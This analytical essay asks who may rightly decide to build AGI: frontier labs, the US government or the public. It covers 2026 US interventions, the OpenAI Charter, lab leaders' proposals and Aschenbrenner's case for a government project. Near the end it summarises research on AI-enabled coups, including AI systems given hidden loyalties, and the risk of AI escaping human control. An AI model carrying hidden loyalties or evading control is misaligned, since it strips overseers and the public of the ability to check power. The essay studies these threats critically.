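# Who may rightfully decide to build AGI: private companies, states or the public

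## Who decides whether AGI is built today, and what would make the decision rightful?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A few private companies are trying to build AGI, chiefly the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The consequences, good or bad, would reach people who own no shares in these companies and have never used their products. The labs acknowledge this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

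Whether anyone may take such a risk on everyone's behalf is a question of legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind or endanger other people. Having the money to build AGI does not confer that right. Neither does the absence of a law against it, though people often argue as if it did.

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), so in recent American government documents it can refer to ordinary software. Outside government, "superintelligence" keeps its narrower sense.

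### Whether, who and on what terms

Arguments about who should decide on AGI often treat three decisions as one: whether to build it, who builds it, and on what terms (testing, safeguards and access). Answering one does not settle the others. A legislature might approve of AGI in principle but allow only a public laboratory to build it. A regulator might set strict terms for releasing a model even though nobody outside the company considered whether to train it.

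That last case is close to the American situation in December 2026. No US institution has the job of deciding whether AGI gets built. Each lab decides for itself whether to start its next training run and needs no federal licence. Who builds AGI depends largely on who can raise the money and obtain the computing power. Since June 2026 the government has begun to intervene, but almost entirely over the terms on which AGI is built rather than whether it gets built.

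### What the US government did between June and September 2026

Trump signed the first measure, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. No one has to decide whether a model is AGI or close to it. The order also specifies that the section on this framework does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

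On paper, then, a developer could refuse to take part, and the government gained no new power to block a release. The administration gave up little by including the disclaimer. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

Ten days later, on June 12, the administration used an existing power when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export control law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even when nothing leaves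 the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for all customers in order to comply.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about the grounds. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) relayed the administration's account that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic countered that the letter contained no specifics, and that the technique it had seen demonstrated found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders have little evidence for deciding which account is right.

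Anthropic was legally bound to follow the directive unless it could persuade the department or a court to lift it, and its customers had no say. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the power to block access. On June 26 he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He later withdrew the controls on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business). Anthropic announced this on June 30, in a post that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, and restored access from July 1.

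The episode made cooperation less voluntary for other labs. Also on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organizations that the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the June 2 order had in practice set up an involuntary licensing regime, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same view. This seems right as a description of June, though the export controls probably put more pressure on labs than the order did, because a lab that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight will think hard before refusing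 a request.

The rules of this system are secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August and had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models it covers and who may read it.

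The third intervention was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

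Any of the companies could have declined to sign, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports.

The labs were less free to slow down. Earlier in September, Trump had threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, as Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Austin's interpretation is that the administration can approve the coordination it likes and keep antitrust enforcement in reserve for the kind it doesn't. The motive is Austin's inference, but the threat was public,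 and it was the nearest the government came in these months to taking a position, in favor of building, on whether to build.

American officials have shown that they can take a finished model off the market, at least for a few weeks. These measures gave no one outside a lab a general power to veto a training run. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts export controls among the first steps of a creeping nationalization, but controlling who may use a model still falls short of controlling whether it exists.

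### Permission, power, belief and right

Legal permission, actual power, public acceptance and the right to decide are easy to confuse. A lab has legal permission to train a frontier model because no law forbids it. Actual power is the ability to enforce a decision, which Lutnick had over Fable 5 for eighteen days in June. A decider has public acceptance when the public believes it is entitled to decide. It may actually have that right or lack it, whatever the law says or the public believes.

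In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) treats legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its use is rightful. Social scientists usually use the word this way, in a tradition that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people comply with authorities partly because they regard the procedures as proper, and not only because they like the results. Social media companies gave people far more access to speech and information, but still faced a revolt over a handful of firms setting the rules because they lacked this legitimacy.

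Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions on removing posts. Abiri argues that this kind of procedure can justify how a company uses its power over speech, but doesn't explain why the company should have that power. The same is true of the September accord. Auditors and board committees may well make a lab more careful, but they wouldn't show that the lab had the right to make the decision.

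People can also be wrong about whether an authority is legitimate. A population fed on propaganda may revere a tyrant, and a fair court may be widely distrusted. Philosophers disagree about what makes one legitimate. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), looked mainly to results. He argued that, roughly, an authority is legitimate over people when they act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Both standards are hard to meet for AGI, because nobody can collect the consent of eight billion people or show superior judgement by pointing to a record of building AGI safely.

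Locke and Raz were writing about rulers, but their arguments also bear on a lab, which commands nobody but can still endanger people. Carmakers endanger people too, but public bodies set limits on vehicles, roads and liability, and can tighten them. The labs themselves say AGI could do far more harm than cars, and no public body has decided that this risk is acceptable.

One reply is that somebody has to decide, and a conscientious company that explains itself in public is a decent candidate. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude, setting out the values it wants the model to have and its reasons for them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) praises the document's seriousness but argues that transparency is no substitute for democratic authorization, in which the public, or institutions answerable to it, give the company the authority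 to decide. A team in San Francisco settled Claude's values, though the model operates in dozens of countries. Abiri uses the term "political community deficit" for the absence of a democratic body with the authority to determine the principles that govern AI behaviour.

The essay's best evidence that public input is feasible and changes the outcome comes from Anthropic itself. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, and a model that researchers trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The experiment supports both of Abiri's claims, but it didn't give Anthropic the public's authorization. Anthropic chose the question and was free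 to ignore the answer, and a sample of Americans could hardly speak for users in other countries. Participants were also asked only how a model should behave, which is a question about the terms, and not whether Anthropic should be building such models.

Abiri's other case complicates the appeal to public institutions. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Abiri argues that such matters should not depend on the moral courage of one chief executive and belong with legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. Yet the demand came from a department of an elected government, so winning an election evidently does not settle every question about who may decide what.

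### Four tests for a rightful decision

The disagreement between Locke and Raz, and the difference between publishing a decision and being accountable for it, suggest four tests for anyone who claims the right to decide on AGI. The tests are a working standard for comparing claimants, and no court or single theorist applies all four together.

Authorization concerns where a decision-maker's power came from. The strongest form is a mandate, which is authorization to decide from the people affected or their representatives. A company's own charter, such as OpenAI's, cannot supply a mandate, because the company wrote it. Opinion polls cannot supply one either. Austin cites a survey in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. The survey is good evidence of what people want, but its respondents did not appoint anyone to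 act.

A decider is accountable to whoever can stop or replace it. An auditor who reports only to the company's own board provides weak accountability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that the financial body works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the labs' version would have no such overseer.

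Inclusion concerns whose say counts. Political theorists often start from the principle that everyone a decision affects should have some part in making it. For AGI, that plausibly means everyone alive and people not yet born. Practice is far from this. The June 12 directive, for example, singled out foreigners, who have no vote in the United States.

The test of competence is whether the decider can build AGI safely or, if nobody can, recognize that and hold back. This is the labs' strongest test, because they employ many of the people who understand the technology.

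A nuclear power station can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a utility runs one under licence, ten kilometres from a border. It has authorization because an elected legislature wrote the law and a regulator granted the licence. It is accountable because inspectors can shut the reactor down, and the regulator's examination of the design and the operators is decent evidence of competence. But it fails the test of inclusion, because people across the border would be exposed to the same fallout in an accident, yet they had no vote for the legislature and no hearing before the regulator. Now suppose a gifted engineer secretly builds a reactor on private land and runs it flawlessly. The engineer passes only the competence test, and most people would want the reactor shut down even if nothing had gone wrong.

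Comparing AGI to a power station may make a mistaken decision to build it look easier to correct than it is. A regulator can close a badly run power station, so a mistake in licensing it can usually be corrected. If the worst fears about AGI are right, nobody may be able to reverse the decision to build it. Accountability that begins after the system exists would then come too late, and it would matter much more who authorized the training run, and whom they consulted, before it started.

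## By what right do private companies claim they may build AGI?

Inventors don't normally need permission to build something, or have any reason to explain what gives them the right. The frontier labs explain themselves because they believe AGI could transform or end human life. OpenAI published the most explicit justification in 2018, in a one-page Charter that was still on its website in August 2026.

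### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is narrower than the usual one because it counts only work with economic value and requires a system to work largely on its own and to outperform people, when matching them would ordinarily be enough. The Charter names no outsider to judge when a system qualifies. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe AGI. But it assumed throughout that somebody would build AGI, and did not discuss whether anybody should.

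OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another's interests first, as a trustee does for the beneficiaries of a trust. But somebody appoints a trustee, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustee cheats them, whereas humanity did not appoint OpenAI and cannot sue it. The Charter names no person or body that had authorized OpenAI to act for humanity or that could hold it to the promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest to enforcing it. They supervise OpenAI's non-profit parent and reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025, but they answer to the voters of their own states.

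In practice the duty fell to the board. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* lists the six people who represented humanity in November 2023: chief executive Sam Altman, two other co-founders and three independent directors. Four of the six lost confidence in Altman and dismissed him. Their reasons were unclear, so it is hard to say whether they were right. Microsoft, a major investor, and OpenAI's staff then overruled humanity's representatives by forcing the board to reinstate him. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* takes the reinstatement as a sign that the company "may already have drifted substantially from its initial commitments".

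OpenAI also argued that it had to build AI, not just give advice, because a company that wants to influence what AGI does to society "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". This argument has some merit. The journalist Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat at the same table as the leaders of the G7 nations in June 2026. Think tanks rarely get that kind of access. But having influence doesn't entitle a company to it, and any lab can use the same reasoning to justify overtaking the leader.

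The best-known promise in OpenAI's Charter was meant to prevent a race to build AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's promise to help a competitor win is unusual, but OpenAI can easily avoid keeping it, because OpenAI decides whether a rival has the right values, whether it is careful enough and how likely it is to succeed. If OpenAI put a rival's chances at 45%, or at 60% but thought the rival reckless, it could keep racing without breaking its word. Such a case is plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard even though Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that what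 he calls "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as 2027. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, somebody would still build AGI, with OpenAI's help.

### From an elected board to "Our principles"

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, lists five newer commitments: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits both the fiduciary duty to humanity and the promise to stop and assist. The closest substitute is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not mention the Charter or withdraw it.

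Altman went further than OpenAI had in 2018 on who should decide. He wrote that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs". Under that wording, the labs would still help make those decisions, and he did not specify which decisions are key or which process should settle them.

Altman was more specific in 2016, when he told the New Yorker's Tad Friend that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Marcus later held that remark against him in *Sam Altman, then and now*. An elected board could have partly met the tests of authorization and inclusion, but OpenAI never created one. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls the 2016 statement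 a lie, though it seems at least as likely that OpenAI abandoned the plan.

Altman's later proposals involved less voting. The New Atlantis quotes his suggestion that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions write a governing document for AI developers to follow. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and two co-founders wrote that the world's population should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The public would set limits on how AI behaves after the company had already decided to build it.

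The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal object to this arrangement in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). They welcome experiments in consulting the public but argue that democratic "inputs" are not democratic control, because a company that accepts input still controls the agenda and chooses where input is welcome. Anthropic's 2023 consultation of a thousand Americans fits that description. The public interest will conflict with returns on investment at many points, such as the choice of training data, and Lazar and Pascal expect returns to take priority, whatever the corporate structure, because tens of billions of dollars have been invested. They want a democratic "greenlight" as well as guardrails, so that the public first decides whether it wants AGI at all.

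They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI on their own. Founding a newspaper is undemocratic in the same sense, but nobody thinks it needs a vote, so they need a reason to treat AGI differently. The reason they give is its profound effect on people who had no part in the choice. The labs' defenders have several answers.

### Freedom, customers and competition

A free society lets people try things without asking permission first. If inventors had to win a vote before starting work, majorities would probably block many things they would later value, since few people can picture the benefits of something that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* extends this freedom to users, arguing that adults should be able to use AI however they choose, within wide limits set by society. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for such liberty in *On Liberty*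 (1859), but he also held that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others. His argument therefore protects a lab whose products endanger only willing users, but is much less help to one that, by its own account, may be endangering everybody.

Sales are decent evidence that people find AI useful, but they don't show that the public has agreed to let companies build AGI. About 300,000 businesses were using Claude in November 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. These businesses chose it freely, and they can cancel far more easily than voters can remove a government between elections. Yet a firm that pays for Claude to answer its email hasn't agreed that Anthropic may spend the revenue on building a superintelligence, and people who buy nothing haven't agreed to anything.

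Using AI also doesn't imply approving of it. Truthdig cites a 2026 study by the Pew Research Center in which half of US adults said "the increased use of AI in daily life" made them feel more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. It also cites a survey of US employees by Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, in which 81% had a favourable opinion of AI in 2019. The latest figures are 43% positive and 53% negative. Truthdig gives no sample size for either survey, and people who use Glassdoor may not be typical workers.

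Truthdig concludes that voters "would likely terminate the entire endeavor", a much stronger claim than these numbers support. Pew asked how people feel about AI in daily life, and someone can worry about deepfakes and still want a lab to look for cancer drugs with AI. The survey in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause is more relevant, but respondents usually answer without hearing the case for each side, their answers can shift with the wording, and no one has to act on the result or take responsibility for it. Polls like these can rebut the claim that the public has consented, but they can't replace a decision by the public.

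Competition is a better defence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If AGI had only one developer, public or private, there might be nobody able to restrain that developer. If there are several labs, customers and staff can leave one for another, and a company that abused its position would face rivals with comparable systems. This is a serious argument against any monopoly, including a government's.

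Having several competing labs does less to prevent accidents. If five labs each ran an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause one is about 4.9%. Competition also gives each lab a reason to hurry. OpenAI worried in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that race has arrived. He describes a handful of unencumbered companies chasing market share and investors' money as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

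### The argument from imposed risk

Suppose building AGI carries a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million, about as many as road crashes cause worldwide in 67 years, at roughly 1.2 million a year. Some company heads have given worse odds than 1%. Truthdig puts Elon Musk's estimate of universal death at 20% and Amodei's at 25%, though Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability, but the argument doesn't depend on a precise figure, since even a 0.1% chance means 8 million expected deaths.

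A defender can accept this arithmetic and also count the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 80 million lives in just over thirteen years, and Amodei hopes for far more, including cures for most cancers. On expected numbers alone, the gamble could be worth taking. But the objection is mainly about who gets to decide whether to take it. A surgeon who is sure an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent. Amodei told CBS that AI "is an experiment", and doctors may not experiment on people who haven't agreed to take part.

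Ordinary life would stop if every imposed risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it. Everybody imposes risks on others without asking, as drivers do every time they start the car. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less meets this condition, because most people endangered by cars also benefit from them, courts make careless drivers pay, and long accident records show how large the risk is.

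Altman and Pachocki (2026) make this comparison in *Built for broad benefit*, where they say that cars became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around them. But societies developed most of these after many crashes, and they had time to do so because no crash could kill everyone. Road deaths happen gradually, whereas the 80 million expected deaths in the example represent a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake or compensate the victims.

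Aviation has stricter rules, even though passengers choose to board. Under certification guidance for airliners, any failure likely to cause a crash should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators must approve an aircraft before it carries paying passengers, and they can ground a whole model, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. No regulator would certify an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing on each flight, even if every passenger had volunteered. Most of the people whom AGI would put at risk have not volunteered, and American labs do not need a regulator's certification before they train an AI model.

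### "Somebody less careful would build it anyway"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll, and that a careful company can reduce this risk across the industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other labs can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they copy its responsible practices when they see those practices attracting job candidates. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, and that preventing its development would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

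Suppose the risk of extinction would be 2% without a careful lab at the front and 1% with one. The careful lab would then prevent 80 million expected deaths rather than impose them. If that is right, people who make the argument from imposed risk are blaming the wrong party.

This is probably the labs' best defence, but nobody can check the two percentages. Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If Anthropic's success makes its rivals hurry, the risk with Anthropic in the race could be 3%. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to develop AI more safely, and this gave OpenAI another frontier lab to race against. Few companies think they are less careful than their competitors, and the same reasoning would justify any company that thinks it is more careful in building AGI.

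The claim that AGI is coming regardless also deserves suspicion, because the people making it have an interest in others believing it. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared one 2024 essay by Altman with one by Amodei and found that both men present AGI as inevitable and their own companies as indispensable to a good outcome. Two essays are a small sample, and the claim could be true even if it serves their interests. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. AGI would be harder to stop because it attracts more money and military interest than cloning ever did, but the example shows that not every possible technology gets built.

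Even if the defence succeeds, it supports only the claim that a careful lab should be among the builders because of its competence, given that someone will build AGI. It doesn't show that anybody authorized the lab to build it.

### What the company heads concede

The heads of the labs do not claim a mandate. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a November 2025 *60 Minutes* interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. The answer recirculated a year later as if it were new, for example in the headline of *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, November 30, 2026).

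In an essay published the same day, Amodei made a more concrete proposal for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside the labs. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and let the government block training runs it considers too risky. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

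Altman and Brockman's post, also from November 30, proposes that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI wants shared rules because caution puts a lab acting alone at a disadvantage. It paused training of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

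Amodei's proposal concedes more than OpenAI's, because an elected legislature would write the rules and a government could enforce them against Anthropic. OpenAI's proposal currently depends on the labs keeping an agreement with one another, although Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Under both proposals, the companies would keep building in the meantime. They also have a financial stake in the details of these proposals. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace.

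Lovely had raised a more basic objection four days before the two proposals appeared. Amodei had just said he wants "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely replied that, for a technology this transformative, any such process would start by deciding whether to build it, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Lovely also thinks the public would vote against AGI if it had the chance, but the polls don't establish this. Lovely's further claim that Amodei would never fully subordinate himself to any government is harder to sustain now that Amodei has proposed letting the government block training runs.

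Lovely makes a more damaging point, that the labs may build powerful AI before governments have a say. In September 2026 CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments", then retreated to "some kind of joint governance" and said it would be "the work of years". But he thinks powerful AI could arrive in 2027. Lovely compares his position to that of an entrepreneur who develops the first nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use. Amodei hesitated because he thought a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

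## Does a national government have a better claim?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shares Amodei's distrust of private control but thinks only the US government is fit to be in charge. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside a 165-page series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The fourth part, *The Project* (2024), predicts that the government will take over building superintelligence and argues that every alternative is worse.

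### Aschenbrenner's case for the Project

His argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military power. A lead of months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete.
2. Democracies put military power under elected governments. Aschenbrenner considers this an enormous achievement, because it lets people settle their disputes in court instead of by force.
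3. A private chief executive in command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Leaving one in command is a bet on a benevolent dictator.
4. The laws, courts and customs that restrain the American government have lasted for centuries. The labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman.
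5. Only a state can stop foreign spies from stealing the models. This would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, as well as physical protection for the data centres.
6. Regulation is too slow. Once AI systems automate AI research, they could make a decade's progress in a year, and whoever is in charge will have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence.

Aschenbrenner is not enthusiastic about big government. He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", and he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. He doesn't expect literal nationalization, though he doesn't rule it out. He has in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government. He also wants Congress to pay for the work and provide checks and balances,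 whereas officials hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from Congress and even from the vice president. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the AGI project's key officials. Once the emergency had passed, private companies would develop civilian uses of the technology.

Good evidence supported the fifth step when he wrote. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) pointed out that no AI company had reached the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels. A company below that level probably can't stop criminal gangs or its own insiders, let alone a foreign intelligence service. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further and asserted that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. But a government could help several private labs protect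 their models, or require them to, without taking charge of building AGI.

### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. He was roughly right about the mood, since the June 2026 interventions show that officials now treat frontier models as a security matter. He also suggested that AI systems able to hack critical infrastructure might finally alarm the government, and the June order selects models by their cyber capabilities.

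Little else has happened as Aschenbrenner described. The leading labs haven't merged into a national effort, Congress hasn't appropriated trillions of dollars for one, and the core researchers haven't moved to a secret site. The Pentagon even spent much of 2026 removing a leading lab's products from its systems, although a national project would need every good researcher it could get. Aschenbrenner's prediction of "some form of" government project is also broad. If large defence contracts count, he will probably turn out to be right, but the forecast would then be much less interesting.

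### What a forecast can't justify

Even if the government does take over AGI development, that wouldn't show that it should have, just as a good chance of success doesn't give a general the right to stage a coup. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and writes that the Project is inevitable but might not be good. If it is inevitable, the sensible response is to start designing a good version early.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, agree with that conditional in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), but they doubt that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer developers but could still leave more than one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government with security concerns could also act through contracts with several companies. Part of this disagreement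 is about words, since Aschenbrenner might call a close enough set of contracts the Project.

His second and third steps give a strong reason for the government to be in charge. Hardly anyone would want a chief executive to command a nuclear arsenal. But a government can command a weapon without building all of it. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons, though they are never allowed to possess a complete one. He also assumes, as OpenAI did in its Charter, that somebody will build superintelligence. If elected governments should control technology this dangerous, a legislature could use that authority to forbid building it. His argument therefore supports public authority over AGI better than it supports a public programme to build it.

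A Project that Congress had openly debated and funded would still have an authorization that no lab can match. Congress could cut off its money, and voters could replace the politicians responsible. A Project that a president started in secret would lack most of this advantage.

### Checks that depend on people who can refuse

The safeguards that Aschenbrenner trusts include the willingness of generals to disobey illegal orders. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the country, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. They worry about leaders who replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, developers who hide such loyalties in systems that others use, and small groups with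 exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning against the labs. He writes in a footnote that a chief executive who wanted to seize power wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have automated most of their work. He doesn't apply this to a president, whose soldiers and officials AI could also replace. The centuries of constitutional success he cites in his fourth step come from a time when governments couldn't do much without human help, so they are weaker evidence about a government that has superintelligence.

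A company with superintelligence might be just as dangerous. But Hadshar and Davidson think merging the Western projects into one would make matters worse. A single project would have no competitor with similar systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover a hidden loyalty. It would also work more closely with the government, combining two centres of power. They consider safeguards such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbidding it to lobby politicians, but they haven't seen a plan that looks nearly robust enough. They ask what would stop a project with that much power from ignoring the rules.

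Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. A lot depends on how likely AI systems are to escape human control and take over. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50%, and who believes that a single project would be less rushed than several competing labs, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single project would be less rushed, because they expect regulation to restrain much of the racing between Western labs and a merged project to intensify the race with China.

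Developers could restore some of the old protection by training AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup. Someone would then have to decide what else a government's AI may refuse to do.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute that Abiri discusses, over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, centered on a version of this problem and lasted most of 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on both uses, according to the summary of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term.

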